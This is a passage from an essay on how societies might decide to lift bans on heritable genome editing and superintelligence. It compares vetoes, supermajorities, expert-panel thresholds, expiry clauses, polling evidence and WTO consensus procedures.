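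Society often catches such mistakes. For example, Armstrong (2016) says in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to find the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, lightly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

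Rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on different theories and their estimates vary more. In the model, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead with a project with a value of −2 is 11%, but it rises to 77% if their errors are three times as large.

Tegmark says the heads of AI companies tell him privately that superintelligence is inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. They cannot all be the only one able to build it safely. Competition also pushes them to build it, and the model leaves that out.

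### When the most pessimistic actor decides

If each actor can block a project instead of launching it, the same formula applies with the signs reversed. Five veto holders considering a project with a value of +1 have a 58% chance of stopping it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and stayed because one giantess refused. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

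Their paper therefore suggests that people share information, defer to existing institutions or hold a majority vote instead of adopting a veto. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the project's true value. If the vote included everyone the project would affect, it would give Baylis and Tegmark the wide participation they want, but at a threshold of one half.

People with a veto should also use it less readily than their own judgment suggests. The paper calculates that when any one of four actors can launch a project, and good and bad projects are equally common, each should act only if they estimate the project's value at above about +1. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should object only if their estimate is below about −1. Armstrong likewise says that actors who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits.

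The best reason to prefer too many vetoes to too many launches is that people can reconsider a veto. Suppose the five actors form new, independent estimates once a year for five years. If any of them can launch a project with a value of −1, it is about 99% likely that somebody will do so. If any of them can veto it, the chance that it ever gets through is about one in 2,000, while a project with a value of +1 still has a 94% chance of passing in at least one of the years. The good project arrives late, but it usually arrives. (Economists call the extra worth of postponing an irreversible step until more is known its quasi-option value.)

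This advantage depends on people changing their minds. If the same actors object every year for the same reasons, waiting leaves the good project's chance of passing at 42%. Objections that come from a settled moral view, or from the biases Macintosh describes, may well persist in this way.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* noted that the argument weakens when people's values differ, because the person who acts alone may have made no error by their own standards. The same is true of a person who objects. The essay lists people who did good without waiting for general agreement, among them Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may support the essay's view, but neither Tubman nor Semmelweis put all of humanity at risk.

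One can also accept the case for delay without making its end depend on consensus. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose authors include Kokotajlo, to hold back superintelligence until 2040.

### Work that moves abroad

Delay helps only if other people wait too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists merely obey their own country's laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations, and the most optimistic government decides whether the work goes ahead.

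A New York clinic avoided breaking American law by having an embryo transferred in Mexico, where the child was born in April 2016. The clinic had made the embryo by nuclear genome transfer, which combines a mother's nuclear DNA with a donor's egg, so the child also inherits the donor's mitochondrial DNA. A clinic in Kyiv soon used a related method to treat infertility. Chapman, writing for The Hastings Center, expects rich parents to travel for genetic enhancements too, if they ever become possible.

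A national ban on gene editing could greatly reduce the number of edited births even if other countries allowed it, since most people cannot afford to travel. A partial ban on superintelligence would help much less, because one uncontrolled system anywhere could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ball doubted that countries would cooperate, and thought slowing down alone would greatly harm the United States. Tegmark replied that racing to build something nobody can control is a "suicide race", and that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company create a system that might overthrow it. His claim about the party is plausible if it expects to lose control, but governments will disagree about whether they can control such a system, and the most confident one may go ahead.

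Relocation also exposes a tension in Baylis's position. If the genome belongs to everyone, one country's agreement should not be enough to permit changing it. Yet *An Elusive Consensus*, in Issues in Science and Technology, records that she co-authored Lander's 2019 proposal, which called for consensus only within each nation's borders.

### Whether people can agree to lift a ban

Baylis argues that people can reach consensus, but all her examples are of agreement to forbid something. Besides the 14-day rule and the prohibition of reproductive cloning, she cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries in which 25 prohibited heritable editing by law and four more by guidelines. She also notes that many commentators accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus, which would make little sense if none could exist.

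Tegmark uses the prohibition of cloning to show that societies can give up a technology that would have made somebody rich. He says cloning became "super stigmatized" before governments banned it. If he is right, the example is discouraging for anyone who hopes consensus will one day end a ban, because stigma makes a technology harder to reconsider.

The 14-day rule helps Baylis more, because it permits some embryo research. But people who disagree deeply about embryos might not agree to the same compromise under a ban. Opponents gain something by accepting a 14-day limit if research would otherwise continue without any limit, but if all research is illegal until they consent, they already have what they want and can refuse.

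A consensus condition gives opponents of lifting a ban less reason to negotiate, because the ban stays in force if they refuse to agree. They might still negotiate if they feared a legislature would repeal the ban anyway, or if they could get something in return, such as a permanent prohibition on genetic enhancement.

A better precedent for lifting a ban comes from the unilateralist's curse paper. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming it, so the halt ended by consensus in less than a year. But this was an agreement among scientists, some of whom had experiments waiting, about how to do the work safely. Baylis wants patients, disabled people, religious leaders and the general public to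 help decide whether heritable editing should happen at all.

Baylis admits that she cannot fully say how anyone would recognise such a consensus. If a fragile consensus broke down after the first edited children were born, a country could forbid further edits but could not undo the ones those children carried.

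## The case for a fixed threshold or an expiry date

If nobody can say how to recognise a consensus, a country could set a numerical threshold instead. The ban would stay in force until, for example, 60% of voters or 70 out of 100 experts agreed to end it. Or the country could set a date on which the ban lapses unless legislators renew it. Both devices still favour caution, but only to a limited degree. The hard part is choosing the threshold, and democratic theorists begin by asking why it should be anything other than a simple majority.

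### Majority rule and its critics

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, only simple majority rule meets a short list of conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike. It must also treat both options alike, a condition called neutrality. And if a vote is tied and one person changes sides, the side that person joins must win. A rule that requires 67 votes out of 100 to lift a ban breaks neutrality, because 60 votes are enough to keep the ban but not to lift it.

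May's theorem does not prove that neutrality is always desirable. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, which defends such rules, replies that a departure from neutrality needs a justification, and that many justifications exist. Its example is a three-fifths requirement for new government spending, meant to offset the influence of special interests that push for that spending. Someone who distrusts AI companies or fertility clinics could argue for a high threshold in the same way.

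The political scientist Douglas Rae compared voting rules by how often people end up with a result they voted against. If getting an unwanted change is as bad as being refused a wanted one, majority rule does best by this measure. A 75% threshold can disappoint 74 people out of 100 to satisfy the other 26. Rae also pointed out that nobody can guarantee universal consent, because some people reject leaving things as they are. Defenders of a ban can accept all this but deny that the two disappointments are equally bad.

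In *Counting the Many*, Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules on grounds of respect. She argues that democracies should presume citizens' judgments to be of equal merit, and that these rules give some judgments extra weight. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new electoral system, which a randomly selected assembly of citizens had spent months designing. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote across the province and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but it failed because the government required 60%. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of the book in The New Republic, the law professor Adrian Vermeule stresses how visible this inequality is, since everyone can see that the side with fewer votes won.

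According to Schwartzberg's history of supermajority rules, the medieval church expected the Holy Spirit to lead the cardinals to a unanimous choice of pope. It adopted a supermajority rule only after accepting that fallible electors would go on disagreeing. A country that replaced "broad societal consensus" with a figure such as 67% as the condition for lifting a ban would likewise be accepting that disagreement will persist.

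Most people now defend supermajority rules as a protection for minorities, but Schwartzberg thinks the rules do this badly. American senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, against civil rights laws. Vermeule adds the political scientist Anthony McGann's argument that a high threshold protects a minority only if the status quo suits that minority. Couples who carry the Huntington's mutation and want to use genome editing are a minority too. If genome editing is banned, a two-thirds rule for lifting the ban forces them to persuade more people than a majority rule would.

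She allows exceptions where a bias has "moral or epistemic warrant". Her main example is juries, since most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Defenders of a ban on superintelligence similarly argue that permitting a dangerous system is worse than refusing a safe one. Her argument therefore allows a threshold above one half, provided its supporters can say how much worse one error is than the other.

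### Weighing the losers' costs

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Raising the required number of votes reduces the harm that other people's decisions may do to that person, and the harm reaches zero under unanimity, when they can veto anything. But a higher threshold also increases the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best rule requires the share of the group that minimizes the sum of this harm and effort.

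The effort and losses involved in reaching agreement rise steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its backers can ignore someone who makes extravagant demands and approach someone else. When it needs all 100, they cannot do without any voter, and voters' rewards from bargaining become, in Buchanan and Tullock's words, "directly proportionate to their stubbornness". Buchanan and Tullock counted the worthwhile agreements that people never reach among these losses.

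Buchanan and Tullock nevertheless recommended something close to unanimity where a decision could do severe damage to an individual. Their example is a zoning board, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours to change the permitted use of a piece of land. This reasoning seems to support a high threshold for lifting a ban on a dangerous technology, but it might also require near-unanimity to impose one. They were mainly concerned with governments taking away established rights, and a ban takes away a researcher's existing freedom to work. Their theory supports protecting people from severe harm, but it does not settle whether the researcher or the public has the prior claim to protection.

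A simpler calculation gives a figure for the threshold. Suppose lifting the ban would benefit the average supporter by *g* and harm the average opponent by *l*. If a share *s* of the public supports lifting it and the rest oppose it, the total benefit exceeds the total harm when *sg* > (1 − *s*)*l*, or *s* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). The threshold is one half if the average opponent loses as much as the average supporter gains, two thirds if the opponent loses twice as much, and three quarters if the opponent loses three times as much.

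*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports an experiment on whether people choose voting thresholds according to what each side has at stake. Participants picked a voting rule for their group before learning how much a proposed change would help or hurt them. They raised the threshold when opponents were likely to have more at stake, but not enough to protect the minority adequately. This is some evidence against relying on a simple majority merely because it feels fair. By the same reasoning, the threshold should be below one half when supporters have more at stake, as families with a fatal inherited disease may.

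Another well-known threshold is 64%, proposed by the economists Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) in *On 64%-Majority Rule*. The paper addresses voting cycles, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that another vote can overturn any decision. Without some restriction on what voters want, any threshold short of 100% can produce cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that a 64% threshold eliminates them if people's attitudes are similar enough. Their follow-up, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the outcome that the average voter likes best.

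The 64% result is useful when voters must choose among many versions of a policy, such as which diseases doctors may treat by genome editing and under what safeguards. It is little help in a single vote on whether to lift a ban, because two options cannot form a cycle. It also requires a fair amount of existing social consensus, which people who disagree deeply about embryos or AI may not have.

### Deriving a threshold for experts

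Voters may want different things, but safety experts are trying to answer the same question. That makes it possible to work out how many of them should have to agree.

Suppose *n* experts each say whether a technology is safe. Each is right with probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. If the technology is safe, an expert says "safe" with probability *p*. If it is dangerous, an expert says "safe" by mistake with probability 1 − *p*. Each "safe" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each "dangerous" verdict divides the odds by the same amount. If *y* experts say "safe" and the other *n* − *y* say "dangerous", the result is:

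odds of safety = prior odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*y* − *n*)

The prior odds are the odds one would give before hearing from the experts. Lifting the ban is worthwhile if the chance of safety times the gain exceeds the chance of danger times the loss. In other words, the odds of safety must exceed the loss divided by the gain.

Suppose the loss from permitting a dangerous technology is 1,000 times the gain from permitting a safe one, and the prior odds are even. With 100 experts who are each right 70% of the time, 55 must say "safe" to justify permission. A 55–45 vote makes the odds of safety about 4,800 to one, while 54–46 makes them about 880 to one, just short of the 1,000 to one required. If the experts are right only 55% of the time, 68 must say "safe".

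The next table shows how many "safe" verdicts the formula requires, starting from even odds.

| Accuracy of each expert | Of 100 experts, if the loss is 1,000 times the gain | Of 100 experts, if the loss is 1,000,000 times the gain | Of 10 experts, if the loss is 1,000 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52 | 54 | 7 |
| 70% | 55 | 59 | 10 |
| 60% | 59 | 68 | Not even 10 would be enough |
| 55% | 68 | 85 | Not even 10 would be enough |

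When the experts are right 70% of the time, making the stakes a thousand times higher raises the requirement from 55 to 59. Reducing their accuracy to 55% at the original stakes raises it from 55 to 68. The reliability of the experts can therefore matter more than the severity of the worst outcome, which is what people usually argue about when they debate thresholds.

The last column of the table shows why independence matters too. Suppose the 100 experts belong to ten schools of thought, each with ten members who always agree. They then provide only ten independent opinions, and at 70% accuracy all ten schools must say "safe", so a single dissenting school could keep the ban in force. The effect can be large even when experts agree much less closely than this. By a standard approximation in statistics, *n* judgments with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1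 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so a correlation of only 0.09 reduces 100 experts to about ten.

How independent the experts are affects how much the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark over the probability of disaster matters. Suppose their figures, 0.01% and 90%, are their beliefs before the experts vote, and that both accept the 1,000-to-one ratio. With 100 independent experts who are right 70% of the time, Ball should want 49 "safe" verdicts before going ahead and Tegmark 56, so they would nearly agree on the threshold despite their very different estimates of the risk. But if the 100 verdicts carry only as much information as ten independent ones, Ball should accept four "safe" verdicts out of ten, while even ten out of ten should not satisfy Tegmark. A ban's designers could therefore do more to bring the two sides together by finding independent experts than by negotiating over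 the threshold. They might appoint people with different training, give them separate evidence to examine, and collect their verdicts before they confer.

### Shares and margins

The exponent in the formula is the number of "safe" verdicts minus the number of "dangerous" ones. A 507–493 vote is therefore better evidence than a 12–0 vote, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet first noticed this consequence, and the philosopher Christian List develops it in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2004). List argues that if the purpose of a vote is to find out a fact, the rule should require a fixed margin rather than a fixed share such as two thirds.

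A fixed share can even turn a conditional ban into a permanent one. If experts are right 60% of the time and a technology is safe, about 60% of them will say so, however many there are. Under a two-thirds rule, a panel of ten has a 38% chance of approving the safe technology, a panel of 100 has a 9% chance, and a panel of 1,000 has almost none. Adding experts therefore makes the ban harder to lift, whether or not the technology is safe. A fixed margin of yes votes over no votes avoids this problem, because a large enough panel will reach it whenever the technology is safe.

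List's conclusion depends on the experts being equally good at recognising safety and danger, which they may not be. Suppose they correctly recognise a safe technology 90% of the time but a dangerous one only 55% of the time, because the danger is subtle. A "safe" verdict then doubles the odds of safety, while a "dangerous" verdict divides them by 5.5. Out of 100 experts, 74 must now say "safe", although their average accuracy is slightly better than in the case where 55 were enough. This is a good argument for a demanding threshold, and it fits the fear that superintelligence might look safe until it is too late. It also restores the case for a fixed share, because the required proportion approaches about 71% as the panel grows.

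Nobody knows in advance how accurate experts on a new technology are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, estimate accuracy from the vote itself and find that the size of the panel then matters as well as the margin. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) had already derived the best special majority from the initial bias in favour of the status quo, the voters' ability and the number of voters. None of these results gives a universal figure such as two thirds.

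List accepts that there may be good reasons to require a certain percentage of support when there is no fact to discover. Support from a large share of the public can give a decision legitimacy, and a minority may deserve a veto for its own protection. This suggests different rules for the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. "Broad scientific consensus" about safety is mostly a claim about facts, so the number required should depend on how accurate and independent the scientists' judgments are. "Strong public buy-in" is about what people want, so a plain percentage makes more sense.

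### How unanimity can mislead

The strictest rule, unanimity, is not always the safest, even though it lets one honest expert stop a dangerous technology. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) proved that if jurors consider when their votes would decide the verdict, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and larger juries may convict more innocent people.

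The same reasoning applies to a panel that decides whether to lift a ban. If all 100 experts must vote "safe" to lift it, one expert's vote matters only when the other 99 vote "safe". An expert with private doubts might reason that, if their vote matters, 99 colleagues have found the technology safe and the doubts are probably wrong, and so vote "safe" too. But the colleagues may be suppressing their own doubts for the same reason, which would make their votes weaker evidence than they appear.

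In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, with 100 experts who are each right 70% of the time and a loss 1,000 times the gain, these considerations balance when an expert whose own evidence points to danger still votes "safe" about 82% of the time. Under the veto, the panel then approves a safe technology in only about one case in 250, while the 55-vote rule with honest voting approves nearly every safe one. The panel is also about nine times as likely to approve a dangerous technology under the veto as under the 55-vote rule, though both chances are tiny.

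Real experts can discuss their evidence before they vote, which weakens the argument. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds conditions under which people vote honestly and unanimity outperforms every other rule. A panel on a technology ban would probably meet some of those conditions, since its members could talk and a failed vote could lead to another. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six in a laboratory. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict against their own information, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but the groups' decisions differed from their predictions.

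The voting rule can also affect what people vote on. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) criticises research on strategic voting for covering only whether a given proposal passes and ignoring how the rule changes the proposal. A company that needs 75 votes instead of 51 may offer stronger safeguards to win the extra 24. If so, some of the benefit of a high threshold comes before anyone votes. That benefit disappears if the threshold is so high that no safeguards could win enough votes, or if the remaining opponents object on principle.

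### What American opinion would permit

In two Pew Research Center polls, American support for editing a baby's genes to treat serious disease at birth fell from 72% in 2018 to 66% in 2020. In the 2018 poll of 2,537 adults, 27% said such editing took technology too far. Macintosh records that in an AP-NORC poll in December 2018, shortly after He Jiankui's announcement, 71% favoured editing embryos to prevent a fatal or incurable inherited disease.

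Like Pew's 72%, that figure would satisfy a two-thirds rule but not a three-quarters one. Pew's 66% falls just short of two thirds, but the gap may be sampling error, which is nearly two percentage points even in a poll as large as Pew's 2018 survey. A legislature that used polls as a test would need to average several or require the same result more than once.

With 72% support, lifting the ban does more good than harm unless the average opponent loses at least 2.6 times as much as the average supporter gains. With 66% support, the figure is 1.9. Most people on both sides are bystanders who would never use the technique, so it is hard to see why opponents would lose so much more than supporters gain. The families directly affected have the most at stake, and many of them would gain. A three-quarters rule for this use therefore needs a further argument, perhaps about the interests of descendants,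 who cannot be polled.

Support drops quickly for other uses. In Pew's 2018 poll, 60% accepted editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease later in life, but only 19% accepted it to make a baby more intelligent. In the AP-NORC poll, 72% opposed changing features such as eye colour or height. A two-thirds rule applied to each use separately would have allowed treatment of serious disease in 2018 and blocked enhancement, which is roughly what many ethicists want.

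The result would depend heavily on who voted. Support for treating a disease present at birth was 86% among people with high scientific knowledge and 58% among those with low knowledge, according to Medical Xpress' *Public views of gene editing for babies* (2018). Among highly religious Americans it was 57%, according to Christianity Today's *Intelligent Designer Babies?* (2018). A citizens' assembly whose members spent months studying genetics might reach a three-quarters threshold that a referendum would not. But people who know more science also differ in other ways, such as education, so teaching people the science might change their views less than the 28-point gap suggests.

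The wording of the question matters as well. In the 2020 poll, 66% of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat serious disease, yet 66% also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* found that majorities internationally also called such research a misuse. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* criticised Pew for causing confusion about what people will accept. Lander's plan required consensus both on a particular use and on heritable editing as a whole, so both sides could have cited the same poll. A ban that includes a polling threshold should therefore specify the question.

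Pew finished its interviews for the second poll in March 2020, so all of these figures are more than six years old. A ban that relied on figures like these would need newer ones.

### Ending a ban on a fixed date

An expiry clause keeps the same majority requirement but changes who must assemble the majority. Supporters of the ban have to pass a law to renew it, whereas without the clause, opponents of the ban would have to pass a law to repeal it.

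In the US Senate, where ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes, an expiry date can determine whether a ban survives. Suppose 50 senators want to keep a ban on some technology and 50 want to end it. Without an expiry date, the ban stays because its opponents cannot reach 60 votes, but with one, it lapses because its supporters cannot reach 60 votes to renew it. The same happens whenever each side has at least 41 votes.

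An expiry clause favours the technology only if the ban ends when nobody acts. The self-renewing moratorium that Macintosh considers contains a date, but the ban continues past it by default, so the burden stays on those who want to lift it. Lander's proposal was partly like this, because its consensus requirement had no end date.

A deadline can also protect the status quo if it limits the time available to change it. Schwartzberg recounts how the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress had approved by well over two thirds, failed when its deadline passed in 1982. It was three states short of the 38 it needed, and seven votes in three state senates had made the difference. An older amendment on congressional pay had no deadline and was ratified 203 years after Congress proposed it.

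Routine renewal can undo the effect of an expiry clause. If legislators put the renewal into a large bill they have to pass, such as the annual budget, anyone who wants to end the ban must get it removed from the bill or vote against the whole budget. The staff who draft next year's bill may copy the old text. The ban still formally expires every year, but its opponents have to assemble a majority to end it, as they would without an expiry clause. Congress has renewed its restriction on heritable genome editing through the budget for years.

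A legislature could try to prevent routine renewals by requiring a separate vote on each one, a fresh report on the evidence, or a larger majority each time. In the United States, a later Congress could change these requirements as easily as it could change the ban. They might still help by making it embarrassing to renew a ban without discussion.

The greatest weakness of an expiry date is that it does not depend on what anyone has learned. A five-year ban ends after five years whether or not researchers have solved the safety problem, and it might end because of a quarrel over something unrelated. How much this matters depends on what other controls remain. If Congress let a ban on heritable editing lapse, the Food and Drug Administration could still refuse unsafe clinical trials. If a ban on superintelligence lapsed by accident and no regulator had the power to refuse permission, a company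 could start building it at once. A government that wanted an expiry date for such a ban would first need to create a regulator with that power.

### Falling thresholds, single licences and scheduled votes

A rule can combine a threshold with a schedule. Suppose the threshold for lifting a ban starts at 80% and falls by two points a year until it reaches 60%. A use with 72% support would become legal after four years, and one with 66% support after seven. A use with 57% support would stay illegal unless its support rose to 60%. Greater opposition would cause a longer delay, but only opposition above 40% could make the delay permanent.

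A falling threshold also gives opponents a reason to negotiate early, because their veto loses value every year. They might accept treatment of serious disease now in return for a firm ban on enhancement, because they could lose both arguments by waiting. But supporters may refuse to offer anything if they need only wait. A Catholic Church rule for electing popes raised the same concern. In 1996 Pope John Paul II allowed cardinals to elect a pope by a bare majority if a long series of ballots failed. Critics feared that a majority would hold out until the threshold fell, and in 2007 Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement.

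Lowering the threshold over time also needs a justification. In the formula for expert votes, the required majority falls as the prior odds of safety improve, so lowering the threshold each year makes sense if evidence of safety builds up each year. Time alone does not produce that evidence, particularly under a ban that stops the relevant research. It would make more sense to lower the threshold after researchers pass specified tests than after a specified number of years.

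Another approach is to license a single use, which narrows the decision. An international commission of scientific academies proposed something similar for genome editing in 2020, and Macintosh supports it. The commission would have limited the first uses to couples like those in Macintosh's test case, whom embryo screening had failed or could not help. Researchers would first have to show that the method worked, national regulators would then have to approve it, and doctors would follow the children afterwards. Critics attacked the plan because it did not wait for societal consensus.

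A licence produces the evidence that a ban prevents and limits the number of people at risk, but the evidence comes slowly. If the first 20 children were all healthy, researchers could rule out only a rate of serious harm above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 healthy children, and very few couples would qualify. Harms that appear in middle age would take decades to find. A licence would also offer little protection against superintelligence if the first use could be catastrophic, though governments could license less capable systems one at a time.

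Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, suggest a way to decide when such partial measures are appropriate. They note that the complaint about conservative bias applies only to rules that require a special majority to change the status quo but not to keep it. A symmetrical rule would require, say, 60% either to lift a ban or to keep it. The drawback is that if neither side reaches 60%, someone else must settle the matter, perhaps a court or a more local authority. For genome editing, a country could respond to an indecisive vote by letting its regulator consider licences for single uses.

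A scheduled vote is the simplest of these devices. The law that creates the ban also sets a date for the legislature to decide, by simple majority, whether to keep it. Unlike an expiry clause, it doesn't let either side win by avoiding the question. Schwartzberg favours a related procedure for constitutional changes, in which a legislature must approve a change by majority twice, some time apart, followed by ratification. This protects against passing enthusiasm, because the majority has to last. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that she is manipulating majority rule to favour the status quo after criticising supermajorities for doing the same.

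Eric Posner has a point, because a second vote gives opponents a second chance. But the delay is temporary, and a majority that holds together will get its way. That may be enough protection for a technology whose harms doctors could notice and stop. Someone who thinks a single mistake could end civilisation will answer that a majority can be wrong twice, especially if it consults the same experts both times.

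## What counts as consensus: no objection or active agreement

Many bodies reach consensus without voting, so they need a rule for how to treat members who say nothing. Under objection-based consensus, a proposal is agreed unless someone formally objects, so silence counts as assent. Affirmation-based consensus requires enough members to actively support the proposal, and silence does not count as support.

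It also matters which proposal needs consensus. If people cannot agree, the ban stays when consensus is required to lift it and ends when consensus is required to keep it.

### Four ways to put the question

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to lift a ban. Under the objection-based rule, the motion fails if more than ten object, and under the affirmation-based rule, it needs 75 supporters. The group might be divided, with 50 people wanting to lift the ban and 50 wanting to keep it, or mostly indifferent, with five on each side and 90 who say nothing.

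| Motion that needs consensus | Does silence count as assent? | If opinion is divided | If most people are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the ban | Yes | Ban stays | Ban ends |
| Lift the ban | No | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Keep the ban | Yes | Ban ends | Ban stays |
| Keep the ban | No | Ban ends | Ban ends |

When opinion is divided, the side that needs consensus loses, however the rule treats silence. When most people are indifferent, a motion passes if silence counts as assent and fails if it doesn't. But if a single objection could defeat a motion, five determined opponents would have as much power as 50, even if everyone else were indifferent.

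The gene-editing proposals of 2015 and 2019 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* all require agreement to lift the ban, rather than to keep it. "Strong public buy-in" in the Statement clearly means active support, and Lander's requirement of a consensus in favour probably does too. If lifting the ban requires active support, the ban stays in place when people disagree and also when they are indifferent. Indifference is a real possibility for gene editing, because most voters may never form a view on correcting a mutation that a few dozen families carry. A rule based on objections would let doctors correct it if hardly anyone objected.

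If consensus only requires that nobody objects, people may be counted as agreeing when they are silent because they don't know about the decision. A government could announce its plan where few people would see it and then report that nobody had objected. A no-objection rule for lifting a ban would therefore need wide public notice and enough time to respond.

### How the WTO reversed the question

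International trade law has, at different times, required consensus to adopt a ruling and consensus to reject one. From 1948 to 1995 the main trade treaty was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When one member accused another of breaking it, a panel usually heard the case and wrote a report, which the members then had to adopt by consensus. Because the losing country was also a member, it could block the ruling against it. This veto grew out of practice. The GATT's text mentioned only voting, not consensus, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), an article on a law firm's website.

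Losing countries usually did not use the veto. According to *GATT disputes*, a history by the secretariat of the World Trade Organization (WTO), members adopted 96 of the 136 reports issued under the GATT, and the losing country blocked 28 of the other 40. One likely reason for this restraint is that countries expected to need the system themselves. The United States, for example, brought 34 of the cases that ended in an adopted report and was the defendant in 27. But the restraint weakened, and from 1990 to 1995 members adopted only 11 of 27 reports.

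People who oppose gene editing or superintelligence have less reason to hold back from blocking a consensus, because they don't expect to need a favour later from the people they block.

When the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995, it began requiring consensus to reject a panel's report instead of to adopt one. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), members must adopt a report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, "decides by consensus not to adopt the report". The country that won the case can prevent that consensus by objecting, so adoption is practically automatic. The panel ruling on Europe's suspension of approvals for genetically modified crops took effect under this rule.

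In the WTO, consensus exists when no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposed decision. Under the GATT, a single member could block a ruling by objecting to its adoption. The WTO reversed this without having to change the definition of consensus. It required consensus to reject a ruling rather than to adopt it, so a ruling stood if even one member objected to rejecting it.

The negotiators reversed the rule in the same way for setting up panels, for adopting the rulings of a new Appellate Body and for authorising retaliation. For example, the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties in November 2026. Under Article 6.1, a defendant can delay a panel until the next meeting at which the request is on the agenda, but cannot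 prevent it.

They did not reverse the rule for appointing the Appellate Body's seven members, which still requires consensus in favour. The United States has refused its consent for years, and all seven seats are empty. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, and Article 16.4 forbids members to consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked the start of appointments for the 95th time, rejecting a proposal from 130 countries, and also appealed to the empty body over a ruling on its own tax credits. It has since refused for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The European Union maintains in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute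 Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019.

American officials complain that the judges went beyond the treaty. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they argued that dispute settlement "was never intended to make new rules". Members have trouble correcting an interpretation they dislike, because in practice they still need consensus to change the treaty's rules. The reform also made rulings hard to stop, so a dissatisfied country had good reason to use the veto it retained over appointments.

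The designers of a technology ban could make the same mistake. Suppose a treaty ended a ban automatically once an expert panel found the technology safe, unless every government voted to reject the finding. No single government could then block the finding, but if appointing the experts required consensus, one government could keep the ban in place forever by blocking every appointment. The treaty would need another way to fill the seats, such as letting an official appoint experts if governments failed to agree within a few months.

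### Who decides whether an objection counts

A WTO member can block consensus by formally objecting, whatever its reason. Diplomats use a similar rule, called a silence procedure, when they cannot meet or don't need to. The chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes unless a delegation objects in time. The UN General Assembly took decisions this way in 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting normally. The procedure works well for a text that negotiators have almost settled, but a small delegation that misses the deadline is counted as agreeing.

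Standards bodies let someone other than the objector judge the objection. In their joint directives, ISO/IEC (2026), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. The committee's leaders decide which interests are concerned and whether an important part of them is opposed. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they may go ahead if they fail, and the opponents may appeal.

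These organisations also use voting thresholds. If a committee's leaders are unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of its voting members can be enough to move the draft forward. National standards bodies vote later, and the draft then needs two-thirds of the committee members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Negative votes submitted without technical comments don't count. A country that opposed a standard for embryo editing purely on moral grounds would therefore not affect the result.

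The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, avoids formal votes. Its participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without appearing to count heads. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the group has "rough consensus" once it has properly considered every objection and either answered it or decided that it isn't serious enough to stop the work, even if the objector is not satisfied.

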